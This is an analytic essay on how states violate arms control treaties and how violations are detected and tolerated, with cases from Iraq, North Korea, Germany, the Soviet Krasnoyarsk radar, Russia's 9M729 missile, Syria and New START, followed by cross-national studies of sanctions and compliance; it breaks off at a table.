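As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s it secretly began work on enriching uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while the secret work went on in other buildings. American intelligence also missed the extent of the programme, and Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 war. We can infer fairly safely from their conduct that Iraq's leaders expected to stay hidden, because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and they knew that discovery might lead to another attack.

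After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA was to check the nuclear part, and a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), most of the rest. Iraq declared some of what it had and hid the rest. Inspectors uncovered much of the nuclear work within months, but Iraq kept denying that it had ever made biological weapons.

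By early 1995 UNSCOM had found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and handed over a large collection of documents, apparently because it expected Kamel to reveal everything anyway.

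Scholars disagree about what exposed Iraq's remaining secrets. Coe and Vaynman credit Kamel's chance defection. Smithson credits UNSCOM with forcing Iraq to admit both the production and the weaponisation, and concludes that inspections can work even against germ weapons. The order of events partly supports each view, because Iraq admitted production before Kamel fled and weaponisation only afterwards. Even so, the inspectors had needed four years, with powers of access that a victorious coalition had imposed and that few governments would accept in a treaty.

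#### Obstruction with little left to hide

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the inspectors, who left at the end of 1998. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them, because Iraq had hidden its work so well before. When agencies reason this way, a government that has stopped cheating has almost no way to show it.

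Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to Saddam's fear for his regime's survival. The United States was running a covert campaign to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also wanted access to the security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

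The recordings are strong evidence because the speakers did not know outsiders would hear them. The pattern of obstructed sites is much weaker evidence on its own, since a government that was still cheating would probably have hidden its weapons in the same places. Some American analysts suggested at the time that Iraq might be protecting its leader, but senior officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

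After the war, investigators offered another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran or his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it. After his capture, however, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. He was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, so he may not have been telling the truth. If he was, this was another case of the transparency–security trade-off, with Iran as the feared enemy instead of the United States.

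Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme anywhere. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and inspectors would have had a much harder job under a functioning dictatorship.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that only the trade-off gave Iraq a reason to refuse thorough inspections. Their own evidence suggests at least one other reason: permanent inspections would have blocked Iraq's plan to resume its programmes after sanctions. Confessing was also risky, because Iraq could not fully account for the weapons it had secretly destroyed in 1991, and each new admission proved that its previous declaration had been false. These motives could easily have existed alongside Saddam's fear of a coup.

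### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992. In May it declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. A bomb needs several kilograms. Inspectors at the Yongbyon plant sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces for traces of past work.

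The samples contradicted the declaration in two ways. First, they indicated several plutonium separations at Yongbyon, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years there are about 16. Second, the mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented, although the two should have matched if they came from a single operation.

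These results showed that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea was hiding grams of plutonium or kilograms. The IAEA thought two suspected waste sites might reveal the amount, and in February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's governing board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April.

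Western observers commonly infer that Pyongyang underestimated what a laboratory could learn from traces, which would explain why it let inspectors take samples that would contradict its account. This fits with the precautions it took against satellite photography. American pictures indicated that workers had covered and landscaped the suspected waste sites. Overlooking the laboratory analysis would be partly understandable given the IAEA's past practice. Before the discoveries in Iraq, the agency had concentrated on checking declared material, and it was only beginning to use more searching methods when its inspectors arrived at Yongbyon.

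No North Korean record confirms the inference, and other explanations are possible. Officials may have known that the plant would contain traces of plutonium and admitted to a small amount as the least damaging explanation. They may have been willing to risk a dispute over quantities because uncertainty about whether they had a bomb gave them leverage. The scientists who understood the risk may not have drafted the declaration. Underestimation still best fits the refusal that followed, because a government that had planned for the discrepancy would probably have prepared a better answer.

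### How long did discovery take?

| Programme | Start | Forbidden from | First suspicion | Firm proof | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Expansion approved late 1971 | March 1975 | 1979–80, after Sverdlovsk | October 1989 | Defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1970 | By 1981, of a general wish for a bomb | 1991 | Inspectors after a lost war |
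| Iraqi germ weapons | Mid-1980s | April 1991 | By 1990 | July–August 1995 | Inspectors, then a defector |
| North Korean plutonium | About 1989; false declaration May 1992 | Inspection duties from April 1992 | 1980s, from satellite pictures of Yongbyon | Second half of 1992 | Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples |

The time to discovery depends heavily on when one starts counting. North Korea's plutonium work stayed hidden for about three years, but its false declaration was exposed within months. The starting date also matters for Iraq's germ weapons, because Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until 1991. Its clearest obligation dates from the Security Council's terms that April. In every case in the table, firm proof required someone who had worked inside the programme or inspectors who had got in. Satellites and other remote monitoring produced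 suspicion at most.

The table includes only programmes that somebody found, so detection may usually take longer than these cases suggest. Suppose that many secret programmes start in the same year and that each has a 5 per cent chance of discovery in any year. Discovery would take 20 years on average. After 20 years, however, about 36 per cent of the programmes would still be hidden, and those already discovered would have stayed hidden for an average of only about nine years.

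Two of the three states also lost control of their secrets in unusual ways. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and the Soviet Union collapsed within about two years of Pasechnik's defection, which led to a public admission and interviews with former weapons scientists. A secretive state that stays intact and undefeated is less likely to appear in the table.

Programmes that governments never started because they feared discovery are missing too, and their absence makes monitoring look less useful than it is. Evidence of this deterrence is scarce, because a government that considers a violation and drops the idea may leave only a few papers in a closed archive. The Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy its germ stockpiles is one sign of it. Iraq's decision to suspend its programmes may be another, but sanctions were also in force, and nobody can say how much of the restraint came from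 the inspectors.

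## Which violators expected to be seen and tolerated?

Some governments violate agreements where other states can see it. Germany rearmed while Allied inspectors were in the country, and the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that was too big to hide. A government that does this either expects other states to do little more than protest, or thinks the violation is worth whatever they do in response. Internal Soviet papers show part of what the leadership was thinking about the radar. In the other cases here, the main evidence of what the violator expected is its conduct.

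### Germany under Allied inspection

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited conscription, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. Allied control commissions could inspect any place in Germany as often as they wished. But they had too few inspectors, and the Allies let the German military appoint the liaison committee that arranged their visits. According to Koch and colleagues, German sites almost always knew about "surprise" inspections in advance.

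At first the army and the arms industry had little to lose by cheating. The aircraft maker Tony Fokker smuggled an entire factory to the Netherlands. If the Allies had caught him, they would have taken equipment they were probably going to confiscate anyway, so his C, the loss from a serious response, was close to zero. Germans feared only one penalty, military occupation. When the Allies threatened it in 1920, Germany quickly met most of their demands, and in 1921 a new German government accepted a second ultimatum.

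Some of the rearmament stayed hidden. The arms firm Krupp designed tanks as "tractors", and almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. But in December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had recreated its banned General Staff, was training volunteers, held too much equipment and had not reorganised its police. Britain and France had planned to leave the northern Rhineland the next month if German disarmament was satisfactory, but they delayed this for a year. Germany then proposed a security treaty, which became the Locarno Pact of October 1925. The troops left in January 1926 and the inspectors a year later, with most of the violations uncorrected.

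By then the Allies knew about Germany's violations. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described them in a speech to parliament. The secret cooperation with the Soviet Union was new to the Allies, but they had long known everything else he said. The inspectors still left on schedule the following month.

German officials had good reason to expect toleration. Britain wanted a stable Germany and worried more about communism and an overpowerful France than about German arms. France wanted strict enforcement, but after it occupied the Ruhr in 1923 it felt unable to act without Britain. Koch and colleagues are cautious about what the Germans believed. Judging from their conduct, they think the German army and industry "probably" saw a good chance of avoiding detection in the early years.

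Hitler rearmed in secret for two years and then stopped hiding it. In March 1935 he announced conscription, an air force and an army of 500,000 men. Britain and France had offered him a new treaty with equal force limits the month before. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of British tonnage and permitted the submarines it had been building illegally.

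In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. Hitler's General Staff expected the much stronger French army to respond. France seemed ready to fight only if Britain joined, and Britain suggested that the League of Nations should handle the matter. Historians agree that the Germans would probably have withdrawn quickly if attacked. But the French greatly overestimated German strength, and Hitler encouraged the mistake. After 1935 he wanted other governments to see his army and think it bigger than it was, because their fear of it kept them from responding.

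### A radar too big to hide

American intelligence did not identify the radar site at Krasnoyarsk until July 1983, although the larger of its two main buildings was over 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. The CIA compared it with similar radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Analysts had little reason to look in the middle of Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade such a radar.

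The Soviet Union could have built a lawful radar near Norilsk, in the far north, but the site was on permafrost and far from any adequate road or railway. Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet arms control experts, later wrote that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, and that cost was the determining factor. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes them as saying that nobody could have imagined "such serious political complications". *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that CIA analysts reached a similar view in 1986, concluding that the radar filled a gap in early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it near transport to save money. Some Pentagon officials disagreed and thought the location ideal for directing interceptors in a nationwide missile defence.

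Former Soviet officials also say that their government knew the site would violate the treaty but doubted that Washington would see it as more than a technical violation. This is unusually direct testimony that a violator expected toleration. The officials gave it years later, when they had reason to play the affair down, but it fits the motive they describe, since a government is unlikely to break a major treaty to save on construction costs unless it expects a mild penalty. If the Pentagon officials were right about the radar's purpose, Soviet leaders had more to gain and may have knowingly accepted more risk.

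Soviet leaders also had to guess who would be in power in Washington when the radar became visible. Koch and colleagues date the decision to build it to 1979. *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, reported that American analysts traced the planning to the height of détente. By the time a satellite found the radar, Ronald Reagan was president and his administration was already accusing Moscow of other violations.

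#### Six years of complaint

Within months, the administration raised the radar in the commission the two countries had set up to discuss the treaty. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space. Few people in Washington believed them. The New York Times report *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* found that many experts who opposed Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the radar was a violation.

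Soviet officials did not believe the space-tracking explanation either. In an internal note from December 1986, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also recorded that the Americans disputed the explanation.

A year later, Soviet ministers wanted something in return for giving up the radar. In *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) suggested a longer halt to construction if the United States did the same at its radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. That promise would have constrained Reagan's missile defence programme. Moscow made a similar offer in public in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar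 Facility*. These proposals are good evidence that senior ministers hoped to trade the violation for concessions four years after it was detected, but they do not show what an earlier leadership expected in 1979.

The United States refused every trade but did little to punish the violation. In 1985 Reagan asked the Pentagon for possible responses to Soviet violations, but none of the measures he announced the next year was aimed at the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but that December he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing.

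In 1988 Reagan's advisers argued over whether to declare the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a material breach, the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* lists the reasons against it. The United States had known about the radar for four years without declaring a material breach, and had already called it a serious violation. Construction seemed to have stopped, and Moscow was hinting that it would take the radar down as part of a new treaty on strategic weapons.

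Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989). He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum.

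Koch and colleagues credit the outcome to Washington's persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. The pressure that mattered concerned a new agreement on strategic weapons, which Gorbachev wanted. By August 1988 the United States was saying that it could not conclude one while the radar existed. The officials who chose Krasnoyarsk were right to expect no severe penalty for years, but they did not foresee a Soviet leader who would care more about the next treaty than about the radar.

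### Russia's forbidden cruise missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, and by American accounts Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

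Coats thought Russia had probably expected tests of other, lawful cruise missiles at the same site to disguise the violation. If he was right, Russia at first expected the evidence to be ambiguous more than it expected the violation to be tolerated. But after the United States formally accused it in July 2014, Russia denied the violation and continued, and by early 2017 it was deploying the prohibited missile.

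Russia could have left the INF Treaty legally and had threatened to. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, presumed that it had held back because it expected leaving to do serious diplomatic damage. On that reading, Moscow thought cheating would do less damage than leaving, even if others noticed. In the Arms Control Wonk article, Krepon guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons Gorbachev had given away, though he calls this speculation.

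The early American response gave Moscow little reason to reconsider. The Obama administration took no public action, though officials told Congress it was considering economic measures and a range of military options. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, more than four years after the accusation. The treaty ended that August, and Russia kept the missile.

### Syria and its protector

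Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped remove and destroy. The UN Security Council had resolved to impose penalties if Syria did not comply.

By 2014 Syrian forces were dropping chlorine on opposition areas. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine, which has many industrial uses, but the convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon. American officials accused the government publicly in May 2015. Syria then used sarin in April 2017, which meant it had either hidden some of its old stock or made more. It carried out another major chemical attack in April 2018.

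Syria could reasonably expect Russia to protect it in the Security Council. In 2017 Russia vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks, a resolution condemning the sarin attack, and the renewal of a joint international investigation that had blamed Syrian forces. The vetoes blocked the penalties the council had promised in 2013. Russia and Syria also disputed who had carried out the attacks.

The military response came from outside the council. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of the 2017 sarin attack. A week after the April 2018 attack, American, British and French forces hit three sites linked to chemical weapons. Both strikes avoided Russian forces, and the United States warned Russia before the 2017 strike.

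Three years of Syrian chlorine attacks had drawn no American missile strikes. Syria may have expected other states to tolerate chlorine but not sarin, though using sarin in 2017 would then have been reckless. Its leaders may have misjudged how a new American president would respond, or judged correctly that they could survive one night of missiles. Bashar al-Assad's government lasted until December 2024, when rebels overthrew it.

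### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, describes how it broke down. In early 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and said it could no longer certify Russian compliance. That February, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty.

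Russia must have expected the United States to notice that it was refusing inspections, because a government can't refuse an inspection in secret. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas and no longer sharing data about its own missiles. Dodge doubts that Russia cared about this response.

In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Dodge objects that a government without inspectors cannot know that the number was small. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried. Dodge is right that losing the inspections made American estimates less certain, but it did not make them worthless. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

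### Why governments hold back

In a 1983 article, Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican critic of arms control, tried to explain why democracies overlook violations. Building on Iklé, he argued that unless the violator confesses, politicians doubt that their evidence will persuade the public. In his view, many politicians have also staked their reputations on the treaty and would suffer if it looked like a failure, and a leader who declares a violation must also propose a policy to make up for it. Reagan's national security adviser recommended the article to the president, and a copy is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

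That last burden gives a government a reason to leave its findings vague. If it makes a firm accusation and then does nothing, the violator learns that being caught has few consequences.

**Disputed evidence** makes it easier to do nothing. One American treaty with the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Few politicians could judge the resulting dispute over whether the Soviets had cheated. Two geophysicists argued that the charges came from a miscalibrated curve. Wallop replied that government scientists had lobbied for a more lenient method because they disliked the old one's results.

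**Protecting intelligence sources** weakens a government's public case. For more than three years after the 2014 accusation, American officials did not publicly name the Russian missile, and Russia complained that it could not answer such a vague charge. Once the Americans named the missile, Russia admitted that it existed but insisted that its range was under 500 km.

**Allies** who have seen less of the evidence, or who have more to lose from a confrontation, are slower to act. NATO as a whole declared the 9M729 a violation only in December 2018. In the 1980s, allied governments agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal but doubted the claim that it was part of a nationwide missile defence. Their doubts had little effect because the ABM Treaty bound only the two superpowers. Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that the allies would have demanded the radar's removal for six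 years without wavering if they had been parties to the treaty.

**A government that wants to save an agreement** may tolerate a breach of part of it. After Russia suspended New START, two of the treaty's American negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, wrote that the suspension did not endanger the supreme interests of the United States, which is the treaty's test for withdrawal. Dodge finds this absurd, because supporters had told the Senate in 2010 that the treaty was vital. Still, Russia had said that it would keep to the warhead limit, and the United States could sensibly value that limit even after losing the inspections. But a violator who knows how much the other side wants to keep the limit can break the rest of the treaty at little risk.

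Fear of escalation can protect even a weak violator. Germany created that fear in 1936 by bluffing about its strength. Syria had a nuclear-armed ally with troops on Syrian territory.

### Does Washington habitually look away?

Dodge's employer, the National Institute for Public Policy, is a long-standing critic of arms control and also published the study by Koch and colleagues. Dodge accuses the State Department of avoiding the subject of Russian cheating until events force it to speak, partly because the department both negotiates treaties and judges compliance with them. She thinks Putin probably considers himself very successful, and that Washington should penalize Russia well beyond arms control, especially by helping to defeat it in Ukraine. She offers no Russian evidence of what Putin expected.

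Complaints of this kind can come very early. On 5 August 1983, only weeks after a satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* called the administration "strangely silent" about it. Washington later pressed the issue until the Soviet Union gave in, and it publicly accused Russia of violating both the INF Treaty and New START. The record better supports the narrower charge that Washington usually identifies violations but is slow to do anything that hurts the violator.

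In 2014, Acton accepted that a response was necessary but thought the popular proposals would help Russia. The United States did not need ground-launched missiles of the ranges banned by the INF Treaty, because it could put similar weapons on ships and aircraft. Russia had been complaining for a decade that it did need them. A US withdrawal from the treaty would let Russia deploy its missile freely. If the United States stopped funding New START, it might lose the inspections that told it most about Russia's nuclear forces.

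He proposed taking away the benefit of the violation. The United States was developing JLENS, a system of tethered airships whose radars could spot cruise missiles at long range. Under his plan, the United States would announce a test of JLENS in eastern Europe unless Russia took corrective action within about six months. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States would keep the airships there and add more interceptors. In the earlier model, this would reduce the gain G instead of raising the loss C. It would also avoid the weakness Iklé saw in responses that merely restore the old balance, as long as the defences worked well enough to leave Russia with an expensive and useless missile.

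Nobody tested the idea. A JLENS airship broke loose in Maryland in 2015, and the programme never recovered. Russia also deployed the missile while the treaty was still in force, which weakened part of Acton's argument. But he was right that ending the treaty would be a poor punishment for a government that already resented its limits.

In *No Losers*, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one party since the treaty was signed. A violator in that position may be content for the other side to withdraw and take some of the blame. The threat to withhold an agreement worked on Gorbachev, who wanted one, but it was much less effective against a Russian government that wanted to be free of the INF Treaty.

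## What do comparisons across many states show?

Famous violations are a biased sample because they leave out the governments that threats or inspections deterred. To correct for this, researchers compare many states or many agreements, including those without violations. Most of the comparisons in this section concern nuclear weapons.

### Do threats of sanctions work?

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that the poor record of sanctions against governments already building a bomb is misleading, because the governments with the most to lose from sanctions never start. Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters all 15, Washington imposes sanctions only on the other five, which can bear them. A count of imposed sanctions would show five failures in five cases, even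 though the threat had deterred 15 of the 20 governments.

Miller tested the idea on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using his own data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In his account, laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, he found, states that depend on the United States for trade or protection have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons, while the sanctions that Washington imposed mostly failed. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he attributes most of the decline in the rate at which states seek nuclear weapons to this deterrence. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

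This finding concerns the response to a weapons programme once it is detected. In the earlier rule, the laws raised q, the chance of punishment after detection, and dependence on the United States raised C, the loss if punishment came. But a state that depends on the United States may also have an American promise of protection, and so less need for a bomb. It is also probably easier for American intelligence to watch, which would raise p, the chance of detection. Many states in the sample had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for some or all of the period, so a weapons programme during that time would not have violated it.

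Miller also concludes, from case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan, that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. This fits his main result, because most dependent governments see the danger and never begin, and the few that misjudge it can still stop.

The threat of sanctions may be losing force. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers of Miller's later book found his case for sanctions convincing, but one asked whether Congress could keep up its role now that each party is tempted to undo the other's agreements, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal. Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, urged Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a government strikes a bargain.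 A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to stop the sanctioned activity.

Some violators are also punished less than others. Kaplow examined why in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (2015) and developed his answer in *Enforcement*, a chapter of his 2022 book. He counted how many of the agreements surrounding the NPT each violator had joined, and found that those that had joined more were less likely to face costly punishment. He thinks other governments infer what a violator wants from its memberships, and use this to judge whether punishment would change its behaviour and how much harm the violation would do if they let it continue. States that join more agreements may also commit milder violations or have more friends, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a government that belongs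 to many agreements has some reason to expect leniency.

### Does cheating spread?

In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, built a theory on this kind of condition. Each state complies only if it believes that compliance by others meets some minimum level. It cannot observe others' compliance directly, so it estimates this from the treaty's record. If inspectors uncover more cheating than it expected, its estimate may fall below the minimum, in which case it starts cheating too.

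Kaplow tested this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. He measured the record by the change in the number of members with weapons programmes over the previous three years. This measure doesn't account for how other states or the IAEA dealt with violators. He then estimated how the odds that a state has a programme change with this trend, controlling for the state's wealth, nuclear technology, recent wars, rivals, allies and type of government.

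The odds that a member has a nuclear weapons programme rise by about 90 per cent for each additional violator in the trend. This makes little difference for most members, because their chance of seeking a bomb is close to zero. For a state that already resembles past violators, a shift from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one goes with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance that it has a programme.

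Monitoring affects how much a state can learn from the record. A decade without detected violations is good evidence of compliance only if inspectors would have found any cheating. Kaplow found that the trend made no significant difference when fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted the IAEA's fuller inspections, but could make a large difference above that level. Inspections may therefore deter cheating in two ways, by raising a state's own risk of being caught and, if inspectors find little, by reassuring it that others are not cheating.

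The trend might reflect neighbours arming against each other, so Kaplow counted only violations outside a state's own region, and the result held. The regional count also avoids a problem with his main measure, which, as he describes it, seems to include the state's own programme and so would build in some of the correlation. He also found that the trend affected treaty members more than non-members, which would be odd if states were only reacting to a direct threat.

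Kaplow's answer on secrecy is less convincing. The data use the dates historians now give for programmes, but governments at the time did not know about all of them. Kaplow argues that this would make the true effect stronger than his estimate. That follows only if the correlation comes from governments learning about one another's cheating. If they did not know about the programmes, something else must explain the correlation. The result held when he assumed that less informed states learned of a programme after five years, but Iraq's enrichment work stayed hidden for about a decade.

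The study's main weakness is that it has little independent evidence. Only nine states had a weapons programme while they were NPT members, and the trend has one value per year for all members, or 43 values in total. The statistics allow for the similarity of one country's record from year to year, but not for events that affected every country at once, such as the end of the Cold War and the American sanctions laws that Miller describes, which both fall within the period. Kaplow published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2022.

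Japan, a case in Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), shows some of the reasoning he describes. In the 1970s Japanese officials warned the United States that further nuclear tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek its own bomb. A Japanese defence study of 1994–95 rejected nuclear weapons, and one of the drawbacks it listed was the harm from a breakdown of the non-proliferation system. Japan was also under American protection both times, so the treaty's record was only one of the things it weighed.

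Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, doubt that cheating spreads so easily. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead to a wave of similar attacks by other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and few states rushed to build a bomb after North Korea left the NPT. They argue that the damage from a violation depends partly on how other states respond. These examples are consistent with Kaplow's results, since he expects only a handful of states to be so close to cheating that news of others' violations would sway them.

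### Why governments keep violations quiet

A government that discovers a violation has a reason to hide it if news of cheating encourages more cheating. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways publicity can do harm. It can persuade other states that cheating is common, so they expect less disgrace if they cheat too. It can also alert a neighboring state to a threat, and that state may then arm itself in response.

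Their model has three governments. An enforcer, in practice the United States, finds out that state A has a secret weapons programme and decides whether to tell state B. If the enforcer can make A stop, it publishes what it found, because B then has no reason to arm. It also publishes if B would comply anyway. It stays silent only when it cannot stop A and expects the news to make B arm.

In an invented example, compliance is worth 5 to B, while a bomb is worth 3 if A has none and 7 if A has one too. B complies if it thinks A is complying and arms if it knows A is cheating. Without any news, B arms only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be cheating.

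But B also knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations. Suppose B starts with a 40 per cent suspicion that A is determined to build a bomb, and thinks the enforcer could stop such a programme half the time. If B hears nothing, it should put the chance of a hidden programme at 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 25 per cent, and it complies. If B starts with a 70 per cent suspicion and thinks the enforcer could stop A only one time in five, silence leaves the chance at about 65 per cent, and B arms anyway. Carnegie and Carson accept that habitual concealment can weaken confidence in the rules in this way.

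The model covers only the second kind of harm. Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so the model leaves out the effect of learning that cheating is common. Kaplow's statistics are better evidence for that effect than the model is.

The study's historical evidence comes from declassified American documents on secret nuclear programmes after 1967. It records whether officials thought exposure would make the state stop, and how many other states they expected to arm in response. American leaders hid what they knew when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to lead others to follow, and otherwise tended to share it. The sample depends on which papers Washington has released, and Yugoslavia is missing because key documents are still secret. The sample also includes states that never joined the NPT, whose programmes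 broke a widely held rule but no treaty they had joined. A government may also keep quiet about a programme simply because the state running it is a useful partner.

A violator that knew of this pattern would have a reason to hurry, because even a government that has discovered its programme may prefer to say nothing once the programme looks irreversible.

Publishing proof can also expose the accuser's intelligence sources. Egel and Vaynman point out that information from a treaty's own monitoring avoids much of this problem, because a government can show it to allies and adversaries without revealing its intelligence methods. They give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory and helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Besides improving detection, agreed monitoring can therefore make a response more likely,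 even when a country's own satellites would have seen the same thing.

An international inspectorate has similar difficulties. The IAEA relies heavily on intelligence from its members, who will share it only if they trust the agency to keep it secret. Members must also be willing to act on what the agency finds. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges*, by an American with experience of this diplomacy, describes how hard it was to gather enough votes to find Iran in violation of its inspection duties, even after the IAEA had documented many breaches. Fear of publicity cannot explain this reluctance, because the breaches were already known. A more likely reason is the burden Wallop described, of having to follow an accusation with a policy.

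### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification terms of 31 agreements in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. Their 0-to-100 score combines six features. The number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Two more, with a weight of 1.5 each, are whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, and how many stages of a weapon's life the inspections cover. The independence of the inspectors and the treaty's terms on national technical means have lower weights.

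Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
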